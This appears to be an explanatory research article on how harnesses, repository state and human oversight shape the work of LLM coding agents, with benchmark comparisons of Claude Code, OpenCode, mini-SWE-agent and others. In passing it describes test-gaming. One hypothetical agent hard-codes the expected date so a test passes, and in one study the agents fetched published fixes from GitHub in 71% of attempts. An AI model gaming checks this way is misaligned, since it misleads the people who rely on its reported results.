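# How Scaffolding, Repository State and Human Oversight Shape the Behaviour of LLM Coding Agents

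## What surrounds the model in a coding agent?

A coding agent is a large language model that works on a software project. It reads files, runs commands and edits code until it finishes a task described in ordinary language. The model produces only text, so another program has to send it the task, carry out the commands it writes and send back the results. Engineers call this program the harness, and some researchers call it the scaffold or scaffolding. The harness includes the standing instructions placed before the user's request, the tools, the handling of long conversations and the rules on what the agent may do without asking.

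The agent also depends on the project it starts in. Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder that stores the code along with a record of past changes. Repository state means everything the agent finds there at the start: code, tests, documentation, instructions, version history and work that somebody left half done. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness Engineering*, write the dependence as a formula:

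$$C_{\text{system}} = F(C_{\text{model}}, C_{\text{harness}}, C_{\text{environment}}, T)$$

Here each C is a capability, the environment is what the project exposes to the agent, and T is the mix of tasks. Zhong and Zhu leave F unspecified, so the formula alone can't be used to predict anything. It is useful as a warning against blaming the model for every failed run. The formula leaves out people because they treat most human help during a run as a sign that the harness lacked something.

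### Repairing a date parser

Suppose a small Python library has a function, `parse_date`, that should accept dates written day first. But it reads the first number as the month, so "31/12/2026" makes it crash and a test fails. A developer starts a coding agent in the repository and types "the date parser test is failing, fix it". The steps that follow are close to those that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives for this kind of request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the mechanics for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

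The harness first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. In Codex, the developer's sentence comes last, after a system message, tool definitions, general instructions for the particular model, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, any instructions from the user or the project, and the name of the current folder. The first stage of processing converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word.

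Several things around the model could already change how the run goes. Without a tool for running commands, the model cannot run the test. The repository may contain an instruction file, which is a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness loads into the prompt. A line in that file reading "all dates are day first" would settle the main question before the model opened any code. The developer could also have settled it by adding a few words to the request.

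The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Here, the request is to run `pytest`, a common Python test program, in this folder. Before anything happens on the developer's machine, the harness checks the request against its rules. It then runs the request, blocks it, or shows a permission prompt so the developer can approve or reject that single action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model called an approval classifier makes most of these decisions instead of the developer. The command may also run inside a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, processes and network addresses it can reach. If the tests download a table of time zones and the sandbox blocks the network, the run ends in a connection error, and the model's next request will probably concern the connection rather than the parser.

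Normally, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The output ends with an error message that a month must be between 1 and 12, which makes the cause almost obvious. In a worse repository, the parser might suppress every error and return an empty value, so the output would contain no hint about months. A harness that shortens long outputs could also remove the error message.

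The model next requests a search for `parse_date`, and then the file that contains it. The existing code can influence the repair. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an account of a software product that OpenAI had Codex write from the first line, reports that Codex copies patterns already in the repository, including poor ones. If the library's other parsers handle each awkward input with its own special case, this one may well get a special case too. Lopopolo adds that anything the agent cannot access while it runs effectively does not exist for it. For example, the team may have agreed in a chat channel that American customers would go on sending month-first dates. The agent has no access to that channel, and the obvious repair would break those customers' dates.

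The model requests the obvious repair, an edit that swaps the two numbers. Claude Code asks for approval before making the edit in manual mode, but not in accept-edits mode. A developer who remembers the American customers can also type a correction while the agent works, and Claude Code passes it to the model once the running tool calls finish.

After the edit, the model requests `pytest` again, and the test passes. It then writes a closing message, and the harness ends the loop and returns control to the developer only because that message contains no tool call. The model could have stopped without rerunning the test, and its closing message might have been the same. Anthropic warns in its glossary that unless the session includes a check the agent can run, only the agent decides that the work is done. A user can enforce a check with a hook, a script that the harness runs automatically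 at a fixed point, such as the end of every turn.

The agent leaves a patch, the set of changed lines. The developer may keep it locally or turn it into a pull request, a proposed change to the repository that a person or a program merges or closes. A person who reads the patch at this stage is doing code review. This is separate from action approval, which is answering the earlier permission prompt, and a developer can do either without the other.

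### The growing conversation

The model ran six times in this example, and each time it received the entire conversation so far. Bolin concedes that the total amount of data Codex sends therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. If each of twenty steps adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation ends up 20,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent 210,000. Providers reduce the computation this requires by reusing earlier work on the unchanged part of the prompt. This works only when the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so changing the set of tools halfway through a session can undo the saving.

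Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one step, counting both what it receives and what it writes. When a conversation nears this limit, most harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier exchange with something shorter, often a summary. Anthropic says that Claude Code's summaries keep the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Claude Code then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk. An early instruction such as "leave the American parser alone" may therefore disappear if the developer only typed it in the conversation, but may survive if it is in the file.

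### What the makers supply and what users add

Claude Code gives the model a shell for running commands and separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. It adds a long system prompt, automatic compaction and a choice of permission modes, and it takes a snapshot of each file before an edit so that the user can undo the change. At the start of a session, it loads notes that the model saved in earlier ones. The command-line version of Codex, whose code is public, supplies a shell, a tool for keeping a plan, web search and whatever else the user connects through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI tools to outside services. Its sandbox covers only its own shell tool, so connected tools have to enforce their own limits.

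OpenCode, an open-source product, broadly resembles Claude Code. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, describe both as supplying dedicated file tools, long system prompts and automatic compaction. They also found that OpenCode's search tools download a program the first time the model uses them, so the tools fail on a machine without internet access unless somebody has already installed the program.

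mini-SWE-agent supplies far less. The model gets one tool, a bash shell, and no management of the conversation at all, so an attempt simply stops when the history outgrows the context window. This bareness has a purpose. SWE-bench, the project behind a well-known set of coding tests, runs a "Bash Only" leaderboard on which every model works inside mini-SWE-agent, so that the scores compare models without the harness getting in the way.

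All of this comes from the makers, and users build on top of it. In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler draws three rings, with the model in the middle, the makers' harness around it, and on the outside the harness that a team builds for its own system. The team builds this outer harness from what she calls guides and sensors (roughly, instructions beforehand and checks afterwards). The makers' harness can change without the team doing anything. Popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite. The team's harness is stored largely in its own repository, so an AGENTS.md file is part of both the users' harness and the repository state.

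Teams also add wrappers, which are extra layers on a harness that already works, such as a planner, a memory store or a second agent that reviews the first one's code. The word "harness" can also refer to an evaluation harness, the software that runs a benchmark and counts the passes. Zhong and Zhu distinguish the evaluation harness, which measures an agent's behaviour, from the harness around the model, which shapes it.

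### Hidden tests and pass rates

The agent that repaired the date parser could run the test it had to satisfy, but benchmarks usually grade the agent's code with hidden tests, which it cannot see while it works. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's final code passes these tests.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each task has hidden tests that fail until the agent has solved the problem, and others that passed beforehand and must still pass. Researchers still compare harnesses on the benchmark, although OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes that decision to flawed tests and to models' exposure to the answers during training.

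Terminal-Bench tests agents on longer command-line jobs, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Each task consists of an instruction, a container (a sealed-off software environment), a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The benchmark's versions differ widely in difficulty. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports a top score of 87.6% on the 89 tasks of version 2.1, while Terminal-Bench itself reports a top score of about 34% on the first 74 tasks of version 3.0.

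Faulty tests make a benchmark's pass rates less reliable. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. The share across all 500 tasks is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that gave the model trouble. In one case the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of its 89 tasks, and the average accuracy of Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model was 12.1% higher on the new version.

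### From agent-computer interface to harness engineering

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) studies the layer between the model and the machine in its own right, calling it the agent-computer interface. This interface consists of the commands available to the model and the form in which results come back. The paper argues that language models are a new kind of computer user. People easily skip irrelevant text on a screen, but a model has to process every token, and clutter can make its work worse. The SWE-agent interface had a file viewer that showed at most 100 lines at a time, a search that returned at most 50 results, and an editor that discarded edits containing certain errors.

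With this interface, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of tasks in a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell in their introduction, but in that comparison SWE-agent had a worked demonstration to learn from and the shell agent did not. With a demonstration, the shell agent solved 11.0%, so 7 points is the fairer figure. The plain shell, the weak baseline in 2024, is also close to what mini-SWE-agent offers now, and with 2026 models Liu and Han find no harness, bare or elaborate, that leads consistently.

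The phrase "harness engineering" spread in February 2026, after Bolin had applied the word "harness" to Codex in January. On 5 February, Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, proposed the phrase for the habit of changing an agent's surroundings whenever it makes a mistake, so that it cannot make that mistake again. The change can be a line in AGENTS.md or a purpose-built tool. Lopopolo's article appeared under that title six days later. In her first memo on the subject, *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler noted that the article's text uses the word "harness" only once, and she wondered whether the title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, credits Viv Trivedy instead. The meaning has since widened from Hashimoto's way of responding to individual mistakes to Osmani's harness, which includes all code and configuration other than the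 model.

### Success, cost and conduct

Three agents could make the date-parser test pass in different ways. The first swaps the two numbers, reruns the test and stops. The second reads forty files before writing the same patch, at ten times the cost. The third adds a line that returns 31 December 2026 whenever the input is exactly the string in the test. All three get the same result on that test. A hidden test with a different date would reveal that the third agent's patch doesn't work, but no test would reveal the second agent's extra cost.

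A change to a harness or a repository can affect an agent's success, resource use and conduct. The pass rate measures success, which is whether the final code passes. Resource use is the tokens, money and time a run consumes. Conduct covers what the agent does during the run and what it leaves behind, such as shortcuts, changes nobody asked for and commands that damage something.

An agent's pass rate, cost and conduct can vary separately. In the first results for Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 34.4% of attempts and Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 33.8%, but Sol cost about 40% less. Both the model and the harness differed, so the comparison doesn't show which one produced the saving. A pass rate can also fail to reflect how an agent behaved. Liu and Han initially let their agents use the web, and in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the project's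 own published fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and disabled network access.

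## Does the same model do better in a different harness?

A model sometimes does better in a different harness, but which harness is better, and by how much, depends on the model. Several comparisons published in 2026 obscured this at first by reporting gaps of twenty points or more between harnesses running the same models.

### Gaps of twenty points and more

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran six harnesses with the same eight models on 106 tasks from office work, data analysis and programming. Averaged over the models, a small harness called NanoBot scored 76.2 and the widely used OpenClaw scored 52.4, a gap of 23.8 points. Each score is the completeness of the finished work multiplied by another model's rating of how the agent worked, and it drops to zero if the agent broke a security rule. On completeness alone the gap is still 21.6 points, so the scoring formula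 explains little of it. But only 22 of the tasks concern software, and each combination of task, model and harness ran once.

The order reverses in a later version of the benchmark, which has 300 tasks, ten models and seven harnesses. On the 274 general tasks, OpenClaw averages about 66 across the ten models and NanoBot about 60. The tasks, models, scoring and harness releases all changed between versions, so we can't tell which change caused the reversal. The original table therefore gives a team little reason to be confident in choosing NanoBot.

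Another large gap came from how the agent had to submit its patches. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 repository repairs, using two versions of the adapter, the code that passes a benchmark's task to the harness and collects the result. The agent solved 19.1% of the tasks with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. (The revised paper averages three runs and gives 19.3% and 71.2%.) With the minimal adapter, the model had to write out its patch as text, in a format that needs exact line numbers and surrounding lines. One mistake makes such a patch unusable, and the grader could not apply the patch on 69.1% of tasks. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's software generated the patch from those edits. Fewer than 1.5% of those patches failed to apply.

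On the tasks where the grader could apply the minimal adapter's patch, the agent solved about 62%, not far below its result with the full adapter. So most of the gap of more than 50 points comes from how OpenClaw was connected to the benchmark. Any comparison of harnesses can have the same problem on a smaller scale, because each harness has to be connected to the benchmark and a poor connection lowers even a good harness's score.

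Zheng and colleagues used the full kind of connection for their main comparison, which covered seven harnesses and three models, with everything run three times. They still found a gap of 24.3 points between the best and worst harness with Qwen 3.6-flash, and of about 10 points with each of the other two models. Hermes Agent always came first, and GenericAgent, which aims to save tokens, always came last. This is good evidence that some harnesses are worse than others, but the differences near the top are small. Hermes Agent beat OpenClaw by 1.9 points on each model.

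### Comparing a harness with itself

Even with good connections, each harness needs more than one run, because models choose their words partly at random and an agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. In an experiment that Liu and Han cite, scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Their own study, from October 2026, therefore compares every change of harness with a rerun, which repeats a setup with the same model, harness and tasks.

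Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, without internet access. They separated the 45 usable SWE-bench Verified tasks in the two hardest difficulty bands, which start at an hour of work, from the other 447 because they expected the harness to matter most on hard tasks. The larger set had enough tasks to measure smaller differences. All seven models attempted the 45 hard tasks, and four attempted the larger set.

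These are the numbers of hard tasks passed, out of 45 unless marked, with one number for each run:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 of 44 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
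| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each of the three harnesses scores highest on two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie on the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven, Claude Code leads mini-SWE-agent by 0.4 points and OpenCode by 1.5 points, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

A run that gains three tasks and loses three others ends with the same pass rate, so Liu and Han also report the flip rate, the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. On the hard set, a rerun flipped 13% of tasks at the median, or about six out of 45. Swapping the harness also flipped 13%, while swapping the model and keeping the harness flipped 26%.

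Equal flip rates could still hide a consistent advantage for one harness on particular tasks. If OpenCode always won the same three tasks and Claude Code always won three others, their totals would match and the flips would look like noise, but a team whose work resembled OpenCode's three tasks should still prefer OpenCode. Liu and Han checked for this with the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, a pair of harnesses had different results on the same task in both runs. The same harness won both times in 5 cases and the winner changed in 7, which is about what chance would produce. For model swaps, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. With so few cases, the check can rule out only a strong pattern.

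The agents also edited much the same files whichever harness they ran in. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, the overlap between two attempts at a task was 0.80 with the same model and harness, 0.79 when only the harness changed and 0.74 when only the model changed.

On the larger set, the pass rates of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points on average over the four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Code sends the most text with every step and mini-SWE-agent the least, so if elaborate prompts and tools raised the pass rate in general, the gain should appear here. The estimates for single models are less precise, with eight of the twelve comparisons excluding a difference of more than 5 points.

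The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how a single run can mislead. In the first run on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap even after correcting for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, had found similarly small differences in July, though without reruns. They tested two models in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, with 50 command-line tasks for each combination. In that order, the pass rates were 48%, 50% and 50% with Qwen 3.6 Plus, and 38%, 46% and 46% with MiniMax M2.5. The 8-point gap with MiniMax amounts to four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points. However, the paper also reports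 that MiniMax solved 17 tasks in Goose and 22 in OpenCode, which would make the gap 10 points.

This evidence does not show that all harnesses are equally good. Liu and Han tested three well-maintained products, gave them the same step limit and repaired OpenCode's search tools before starting. GenericAgent's three last-place finishes are compatible with their result.

### OpenCode's deficit and its lead

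Liu and Han also found two large differences, both involving OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode passed 70.1% of tasks, compared with 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. When matched task by task, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points.

The likely cause is the output cap, which limited each model response to 32,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reasoned for so long that it reached the cap before acting. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not, so the attempt stops. The cap ended 34 OpenCode attempts. All but one failed, and 32 of them left the repository unchanged. In Claude Code, the cap interrupted 52 attempts on the same tasks but ended only one.

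If the cap causes the deficit, raising it should help. Liu and Han took the 73 tasks where the cap had ended at least one OpenCode attempt, and ran each twice with the old cap and twice with a cap of 131,000 tokens. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about 8% of the time. They also gave OpenCode the continuation prompt that Claude Code uses, on 41 tasks where it had failed by hitting the cap or leaving the repository unchanged. The average pass rate rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, a difference chance could easily produce. The prompt fired in only 15% of these attempts, although the cap had cut off 33 of the 41 original ones. The model evidently doesn't hit the cap on the same tasks every time, so the experiment had few opportunities to show a benefit.

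Truncation probably isn't the whole explanation either. Leaving out every task on which either harness hit a limit or lost its attempt to a fault narrows OpenCode's deficit, but it still trails Claude Code by 3.4 points and mini-SWE-agent by 4.6. Liu and Han ruled out OpenCode's shorter time limit as a cause, since it ended none of OpenCode's attempts on these tasks.

Later results from Yao and colleagues also hint that the output cap had lowered OpenCode's earlier scores. When they set the cap to the maximum that each model supports, OpenCode scored 65.1 with Qwen3.8-27B, the highest of the seven harnesses, while Claude Code scored 61.7. This is weak evidence, because the tasks were different and each ran only once.

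The other large difference favours OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode passed 27 tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, a difference of 14 points with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. On the larger set, the same two harnesses are less than 2 points apart. Nobody has explained OpenCode's lead on the hard set. It is the largest of 21 comparisons on that set, and the largest of many noisy figures is usually an overestimate. The two runs agree closely, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, although both runs used the same 45 tasks.

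A harness can also have an obvious failure without solving many fewer tasks. In one run with Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent's conversations outgrew the context window in 11 of the 45 attempts at hard tasks. Both other harnesses also failed on 8 of those 11 tasks.

### What a variance share can hide

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) measured how much the harness contributes to differences in outcomes. They ran three open-weight models in three harnesses (mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi) on the 642 repository tasks left after they had repaired or discarded faulty ones. They then divided the variance in outcomes, meaning the spread of passes and failures over all attempts, among its possible sources. The task accounts for 32% of the variance, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3% and the particular pairing of model and harness for 0.4%. They call the remaining 65% task-by-run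 variation.

A share of 0.3% sounds negligible, but even useful improvements have small shares when every attempt ends in a plain pass or fail. Take two harnesses whose pass rates differ by $d$ around an average of $p$, with equally many attempts in each. The harness's share of the variance is

$$\frac{(d/2)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

If the average is 50% and the harnesses are 10 points apart, the harness accounts for 0.0025 divided by 0.25, or 1%, of the variance in outcomes. OpenCode's 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would account for about 2%. Almost all the remaining variance in such data comes from task difficulty and chance in single attempts.

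Squaring also exaggerates the difference between model and harness. In Dan and colleagues' data, the model's share is nine times the harness's, but the averages span 8.5 points across the three models and 3 points across the three harnesses, a ratio of about three to one.

Averaging over models hides still more:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
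| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Pi is marginally the best harness for GLM-5.3 and clearly the worst for Inkling. Inkling's scores vary by 7.5 points across harnesses, but the harness's share of the overall variation reflects only part of that. The other two models vary less, and some of Inkling's spread is attributed to the pairing of model and harness instead of the harness alone. A team running Inkling in Pi would still cut its failures roughly in half, from about 102 tasks to 54, by moving to OpenCode.

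The 65% also mixes luck with any reliable advantage a harness has on certain tasks, because each combination attempted each task only once. Liu and Han found no sign of such advantages in their repeated runs, which are better suited to detecting them.

Variance shares also depend on which models and harnesses are compared. Adding one bad harness raises the harness's share, and adding one weak model raises the model's. That may be why *How good is your harness?*, which separates the two effects on Terminal-Bench 2.0, reaches the very different conclusion that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. That benchmark's public leaderboard does contain wide gaps between harnesses. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds GPT-5 listed at 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex, but this comparison is observational because it relies on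 whatever people chose to submit. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, one model's scores span 4.9 points across five harnesses, while scores in one harness span 16.8 points across twelve models. Those figures come mostly from single runs.

### Preamble, history and steps

Harnesses can differ more in cost than in pass rate, and Liu and Han found their largest cost differences again when they repeated the runs. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, an attempt in Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as one in OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Over both runs, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 and OpenCode solved 36 of 90, but this difference was not detectable statistically. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

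They trace the cost to three things. The preamble is the system prompt and tool definitions, which the harness sends again with every step. The retained history is whatever the harness keeps from earlier steps. The number of steps multiplies both. Ignoring compaction, the input adds up to roughly

$$\text{input tokens} \approx NP + h\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

for $N$ steps, a preamble of $P$ tokens and $h$ tokens added to the history at each step. The second term is the quadratic growth that Bolin described for Codex, and in a long task it soon outweighs the preamble.

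For GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the first run looked like this:

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble (tokens) | 16,581 | 829 | 7,025 |
| Steps per attempt | 88.1 | 80.2 | 55.1 |
| Input per step (tokens) | 75,286 | 45,897 | 35,039 |
| Cost per attempt (yuan) | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Tasks passed, out of 45 | 22 | 20 | 18 |

Claude Code took only a tenth more steps than mini-SWE-agent, so its extra cost comes mainly from sending more text at each step. Its preamble was twenty times as long, and it kept more text from earlier steps. That text apparently included the model's own reasoning, which Liu and Han infer because the totals do not add up without it. OpenCode was cheapest because it sent the least text per step and took the fewest steps.

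With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the number of steps matters more. mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps, each adding about 1,037 tokens to the history, while Claude Code averaged 104 steps, each adding about 1,308. The formula gives roughly 10 million input tokens per attempt for mini-SWE-agent and 9 million for Claude Code. The preamble makes up about 1% of mini-SWE-agent's total, and a team that picked it for its short prompt would have used the most tokens. The costs were still close, at 1.02 yuan per attempt in mini-SWE-agent and 0.98 in Claude Code, because DeepSeek charges 3.3% of the normal price for text it has already processed.

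With other models, the harness hardly affects the cost. The most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, and 3% more with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set. Dan and colleagues also found that the harness's effect depends on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

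Vats and Golev report a far bigger gap. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1,147,740 tokens per solved task and Goose 28,142, a ratio of about 40, although the average attempt took 22 turns in OpenCode and 18 in Goose. This ratio is probably not robust, although Vats and Golev consider it so because it rests on each harness's own total. They list differences in how the harnesses count tokens among the likely causes of the gap. Goose's total works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which is too little to hold a system prompt, shared instructions, the task and a growing conversation. In Yao and colleagues' later results, where the totals include repeated input, OpenCode uses at most four times as many tokens as Goose on the general tasks, and fewer with two of the ten models.

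Harnesses that cost more to run sometimes solve more tasks, but not always. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GenericAgent solved 71.5% of the 350 tasks for \$12, Hermes Agent solved 81.7% for \$36, and ZeroClaw solved 76.1% for \$99.

### Why the pairing matters

A harness works well only if the model uses its tools as the designers expected. In Yao and colleagues' later results, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, while most of the other models stayed within 5 to 10 points across all seven harnesses. In the inspected attempts, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, 68 of them to `read` or `read_file`. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, but in Goose the model has to read text through the shell, as other models did. The bad calls occurred on 33 of 261 tasks, too few to explain the 39-point gap on their own. Yao and colleagues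 also describe attempts in Goose that reached the key decisions but kept going over the details without writing a plan.

A poorly matched harness may hurt weaker models more. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which crosses four harnesses with five models, attributes this finding to Yao and colleagues. Two other comparisons fit the pattern. The weakest of the three models in each had the widest spread in scores across harnesses, Inkling in Dan and colleagues' comparison and Qwen 3.6-flash in Zheng and colleagues'. This is partly because a model that already passes 97% of tasks has little room to improve. One exception is OpenCode's 14-point lead, which appeared with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the stronger models that Liu and Han tested.

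Training can also make a model dependent on a particular harness. Developers often fine-tune open models (train them further) on records of successful agent runs, and most public collections of these records come from OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four fine-tuned models in other harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B solved 49.7% of tasks in OpenHands but 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not parse. Most of its attempts in OpenCode contained no usable action.

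Thangarajah and colleagues blame the fine-tuning, since the models' scores varied by fewer points between harnesses before it. This is not very convincing, because the original Qwen3-32B lost a larger share of its score in mini-SWE-agent than the fine-tuned Nebius model did. Its score fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0%, a loss of nearly three quarters, while the Nebius model lost about three fifths. Some of the drop must come from mini-SWE-agent being harder for models of this size. The OpenCode result is stronger evidence that fine-tuning is to blame, because the original model scored 18.4% there and did worse after fine-tuning. Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that the models had learned OpenHands' way of planning a task, but when they had two of the models write a plan first, scores rose by only about 2 points.

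If training ties models to harnesses, a company's model should do best in that company's own harness. GPT-5's high leaderboard score in Codex fits that idea, but more controlled comparisons give it little support. Liu and Han found no advantage for Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on the hard tasks. On 391 of the easier ones, it passed 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode, but the lead was not significant after correction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and 19 to 23 in the other three. Yao and colleagues ran three versions of GPT-5.6 in seven harnesses, and none of the three scored highest in Codex on the 274 general tasks. On the 26 multimodal tasks, two versions scored highest in Codex, one of them by less than half a point.

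## Which parts of a harness change the agent's work?

Two complete harnesses differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which part made the difference. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a small harness and changed its tools, its handling of long conversations and its planning one at a time. They ran each of 22 versions with four open-weight models on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which makes 176 settings. The models were Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three from the Nemotron-3 family, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. Each task ran only once per setting, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

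### A shell or a set of tools

With only a shell, the model searches a project by writing a command such as `grep -rn parse_date .`. Dedicated tools instead provide named operations with fixed inputs. Fan and colleagues' harness had a shell and dedicated tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and for fetching web pages. In the shell-only version, the model did all of this through commands.

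The format of an edit affects what the model sees next. The `edit_file` tool takes a file path, the old text and the new text. The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces, and must occur only once unless the model asks to replace every occurrence. Suppose the date library has the line `month = int(parts[0])` in both the day-first parser and the American one. A request to replace that line fails with an error about the ambiguous match, so the model will probably try a more precise edit. The shell command `sed` would change both lines and print nothing. The model might then run the tests without checking the edit, and if none covers the American parser, the mistake stays in the code.

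The harness also rejects an `edit_file` request if the model hasn't read the whole file, and it checks Python files for syntax errors and undefined names after each edit. Edits through the shell skip both checks. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the checks.

The length of a tool's output also affects the agent's work. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) describes a Django repair in which Codex ran a broad keyword search that matched a lot of unrelated data. The output reached the shell tool's limit of about 40,000 characters, and the harness cut the rest. In another run, a narrower search returned 1,514 characters. A broad search can therefore give the model more text to process at every later step and still omit the line it needs.

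Fan and colleagues measured these pass rates and costs per task with and without the dedicated tools:

| Model | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, \$0.09 | 10.2%, \$0.03 | 13.5%, \$0.14 | 3.4%, \$0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, \$0.34 | 42.4%, \$0.35 | 28.1%, \$0.28 | 23.6%, \$0.41 |
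| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, \$2.33 | 69.4%, \$1.11 | 44.9%, \$2.43 | 50.6%, \$1.70 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6%, \$3.14 | 45.4%, \$1.72 | 37.1%, \$2.22 | 43.8%, \$2.75 |

They conclude that dedicated tools help models that are weak at the shell, while models that are good at it do as well with the shell alone and cost less. The largest Nemotron is the clearest example of the second group. With only a shell, it did more in each command. On SWE-bench, the median size of its largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54, and it went back to files it had already edited less often, 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6.

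The smallest Nemotron model kept calling tools that weren't available, as Qwen did in Goose. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a call, so some of its drop in performance may come from how this harness handles unknown tools.

A model's overall strength is a poor predictor of how well it works with only a shell. Mistral had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models with all tools, but it scored 23 points lower with only a shell, and a third of those shell-only runs ended before it had edited any file. On Terminal-Bench, it solved six more tasks with only a shell, which could be chance, and each attempt cost more. The claim that capable models save money with only a shell therefore rests mostly on one model, Nemotron-3 550B.

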